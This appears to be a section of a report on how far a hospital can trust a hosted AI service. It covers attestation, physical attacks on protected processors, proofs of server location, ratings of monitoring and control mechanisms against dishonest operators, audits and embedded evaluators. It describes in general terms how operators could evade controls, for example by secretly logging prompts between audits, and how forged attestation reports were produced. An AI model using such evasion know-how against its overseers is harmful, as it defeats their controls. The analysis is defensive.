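Allen and colleagues describe automated decisions as a chain that runs from what a person wants, through a program and its input, to an output. Attestation covers only the program's step from input to output. A component that fetches data from the web can prove that a figure came from a particular site, but not that the site is right. If a drug database gives the wrong maximum dose, the hospital can receive a wrong answer with valid proofs attached to every step.

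The operator also keeps the information it needs to run its business. It usually knows which customer sent a request, when, and roughly how long the request was, even if it can't decrypt the text. It might infer from a sudden run of long questions at three in the morning that the hospital has an emergency. If a doctor reports a bad answer by pasting the conversation into an email, the text goes to the operator's support staff, whose inbox isn't covered by any measurement. The hospital therefore has to trust the operator's handling of bills, support requests and crash reports, or keep patients' details out of them.

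Finally, the hospital depends on the operator to keep the service running. The operator can switch it off, put the hospital's requests at the back of the queue, or withdraw a model at short notice. Doctors therefore need another way to look up a dose.

### Who can touch the machine

In September and October 2025, university researchers disclosed three attacks on protected processors: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three require hands-on access to the server, but the equipment costs only $50 to $1,000 for the first two (Keysight, *Security Highlight*, 2025) and less than $1,000 for TEE.fail (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*).

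WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on machines with an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the attack to current machines, including servers protected by Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. It also undermined NVIDIA's protected accelerators, because they rely on the processors in those servers. According to the Ritual employee's post, the researchers forged a TDX report with meaningless measurements, and it passed Intel's standard check at the highest level of trust. The hospital's client would therefore have accepted a forged report that contained the approved measurement.

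Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its protections. AMD's response, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says the same and adds that AMD plans no mitigations. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

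Customers buy the technology partly as protection against dishonest insiders, and an insider at a data centre may be able to open a server. The companies are right that their technical documents excluded these attacks, but for the hospital, the exclusion matters more than whether it should have known about it.

Later fixes have been partial:

- Intel recommends a stronger memory-protection mode, available on some newer processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Its technical paper of April 2026 still rates the confidentiality of memory under physical attack as only "partial", even in that mode (Intel (2026) lists no protection at all against someone who restores old memory contents).
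- AMD did release defences, from December 2025, for a different problem that also required physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* explains that the company chose to do so although it considered the problem out of scope.
- For TEE.fail itself, the Ritual employee writes that no update can remove the weakness, which will last as long as the hardware.

Some attacks need no physical access to the machine. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a flaw in AMD processors that let a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory using software alone.

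The risk from physical attacks depends on who has the machine. If the hospital's operator rents servers in a large data centre, the operator's engineers normally can't get near them. The Ritual employee describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's sites, so an attacker would probably need help from inside. If the operator keeps the servers in its own building, attestation protects the hospital much less. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, which the operator already has.

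The post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's protected machines before moving to Apple, as saying that the technology cannot really remove the host from the list of parties a customer trusts. In her view, its purpose is to make it too expensive for anyone to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data. Her claim is more modest than most vendors' and fits the evidence from the physical attacks better.

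### Proving where a server is

An ordinary attestation report does not show where the machine is. The Ritual employee points out that anyone can run Google's published firmware on their own TDX machine and get a report that looks as if it came from Google's data centre. An operator could therefore promise the hospital a well-guarded server but actually use one in a garage.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes combining the chip maker's root of trust with one from the company that owns the infrastructure, so that a report also ties the workload to a known data centre. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) drafts a standard way to do part of this on Intel machines. Each machine's report contains a unique identifier, and the owner, or someone acting for it, signs a separate statement that the machine with that identifier belongs to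 the owner. The hospital's client could then reject a report, even a valid one, if it came from a machine that had no such statement from the expected company.

A signed statement of ownership can go out of date because companies sell and retire servers. The draft has no built-in way to withdraw one, so an expiry date is the only automatic limit. Bronk and colleagues advise short validity periods, although Intel's own tool defaults to five years.

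The statement also doesn't show that nobody has opened the machine. The hospital now knows which company owns it, but still has to trust that company's guards, staff and procedures. This is better than an unknown owner, because the hospital can name the company in a contract, inspect its building or ask somebody else to inspect it.

### What existing controls can do against an operator

Fewer of today's controls will restrain an operator that can spend more. In the *Beyond Training* taxonomy of September 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or limiting a model while it answers requests, and found that 15 already had a technical basis in commercial products. These 15 include usage records, output filters, rate limits, sandboxes for tools and procedures for suspending a customer.

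Ansari counted a mechanism among the 15 if a major provider sold the technology it needs, whether or not that technology was ready to enforce a rule on an unwilling company. For example, he included reports of a developer's own safety tests, although no provider in his comparison offered a cryptographic proof of the results. He left out TEE attestation because none of the four providers let customers verify it through their ordinary model services.

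He then considered who might want to defeat each mechanism and how capable they were. The highest level of capability is that of a state. The number of mechanisms he judged adequate falls sharply, especially when the adversary is the deployer, which here means the operator:

| Adversary's capability | Adequate against a user | Adequate against an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
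| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High (state level) | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Most of these mechanisms score zero in the operator column because they run on the platform they are supposed to restrain. A state that builds its own servers can leave them out. Only three mechanisms offer even partial protection against such a state: TEE attestation, signed records of tool calls, and rate limits. Attestation and signatures rely on keys that the state can't easily forge but might steal. Rate limits still apply wherever the state has to use somebody else's platform.

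The middle row is more relevant to the hospital, because its operator is a company, not an intelligence service. The two mechanisms Ansari rated adequate in that row, attestation and signed tool records, both use cryptography. This supports the general case for using structural guarantees to protect against an operator that has skilled engineers and something to gain.

The exact numbers deserve less weight because they are mostly one author's judgements. A second rater checked only seven of the readiness ratings and agreed on five. Ansari rated attestation adequate against a medium-capability operator but not against a low-capability one, which is odd because the low-capability operator should be easier to stop. He also rated attestation as he expected it to work once providers offered it. His evidence on providers dates from May 2026, before Cohere began selling an attested service in September.

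### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Where no technical proof exists, a hospital can rely on outsiders who have inspected the company. Large providers already publish some such evidence. Anthropic, for example, lists several security certifications, including a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. The report is good evidence that the company manages passwords and access properly, but weak evidence about any particular answer the AI gives, because auditors examine samples, usually of procedures.

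Audits are less likely to catch secret logging if the operator knows when they will happen. Suppose an auditor makes four unannounced one-day visits a year, and the operator secretly logs prompts on ten days. If the auditor can notice the logging only while it is happening, the chance of catching it is about 10% (1 − (355/365)⁴). If the operator knows the dates in advance, the chance is close to zero. The auditor would do much better with a record of configuration changes that the operator can't erase, since one visit could then cover the whole year.

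An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside the company for a long period with continuing access to its systems. An embedded evaluator at xAI might have seen the altered prompt the same morning, even if it had produced no strange answers. Ansari notes that a company reporting its own test results could skip a test, test a different model or publish only the good scores. An evaluator who chooses the tests and watches them run can rule out much of this.

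How far the hospital can rely on her word depends on her terms of employment. If she must ask the operator's engineers for each file, she sees only what they choose to show her. If the operator can dismiss her, she has a reason to stay quiet. If she can't tell customers what she finds, her position is much like that of OpenAI's cleared staff at the Pentagon, who may notice a breach but can't publish classified details of it. The hospital should ask who pays her, which systems she can search without permission, and whom she may warn. It should also ask whether she can read prompts, because anyone who can read them could leak them.

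Auditors can check some things that attestation can't, such as whether the operator has a second, unmeasured server, whether support staff keep patients' emails, and whether a pharmacist has checked the drug list. But an auditor can't watch every request, whereas a client can demand a valid attestation report before sending each one. A hospital that could choose both would use attestation for the exact promises and auditors for the rest. If it can have only an audit, it still relies on the operator's honesty between checks, though being audited gives the operator more reason to be honest.

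### Four ways to buy the service

If the developer has published the model's weights, the hospital could also run the model itself and become the operator. Its own administrators could log prompts or turn off the filter, but many of them can already see patients' records, so this exposes the patients to few new people. The hospital could check the hash of the weights directly and disconnect the server from the internet. But it would have to buy accelerators, employ people who can run them, and choose from the models that developers publish. It would also have to fix its own security flaws, which a small hospital might do worse than a specialist company.

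The table compares this with an ordinary internet service (an API), the same service with regular outside audits, and an attested service. It assumes that the attested software includes the filter, the drug list and the check on outside addresses, and that the hospital controls its own client. All four arrangements depend on the hardware and compilers having no hidden functions, so the table lists chip makers only where the hospital relies on their signatures. For promise 3, trusting that the filter runs is separate from trusting its verdicts, which can be wrong under any arrangement.

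| Promise | Ordinary API | Audited API | Attested service | Self-hosted open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The service does not store prompts | Operator, data-centre owner and every other company that handles the text | The same companies between checks; the auditor | Chip makers; whoever reviews and approves releases; data-centre owner, not to attack the hardware | Hospital's administrators; authors of the server software |
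| 2. The named model answers | Operator; developer, if it runs the model | The same companies between checks; the auditor | Chip makers; reviewers of the code that checks the weights; developer, for the correct hash; data-centre owner | Hospital's administrators; developer, for the correct hash |
| 3. Every answer passes the dose filter | Operator | Operator between checks; the auditor | Chip makers; reviewers of the filter; whoever maintains the drug list; data-centre owner | Hospital's administrators; pharmacists who maintain the drug list |
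| 4. The model cannot send data to outside addresses | Operator, for the tools and network settings | Operator between checks; the auditor | Chip makers; reviewers of the address check; owners of any permitted addresses; data-centre owner | Hospital's network staff; owners of any permitted addresses |
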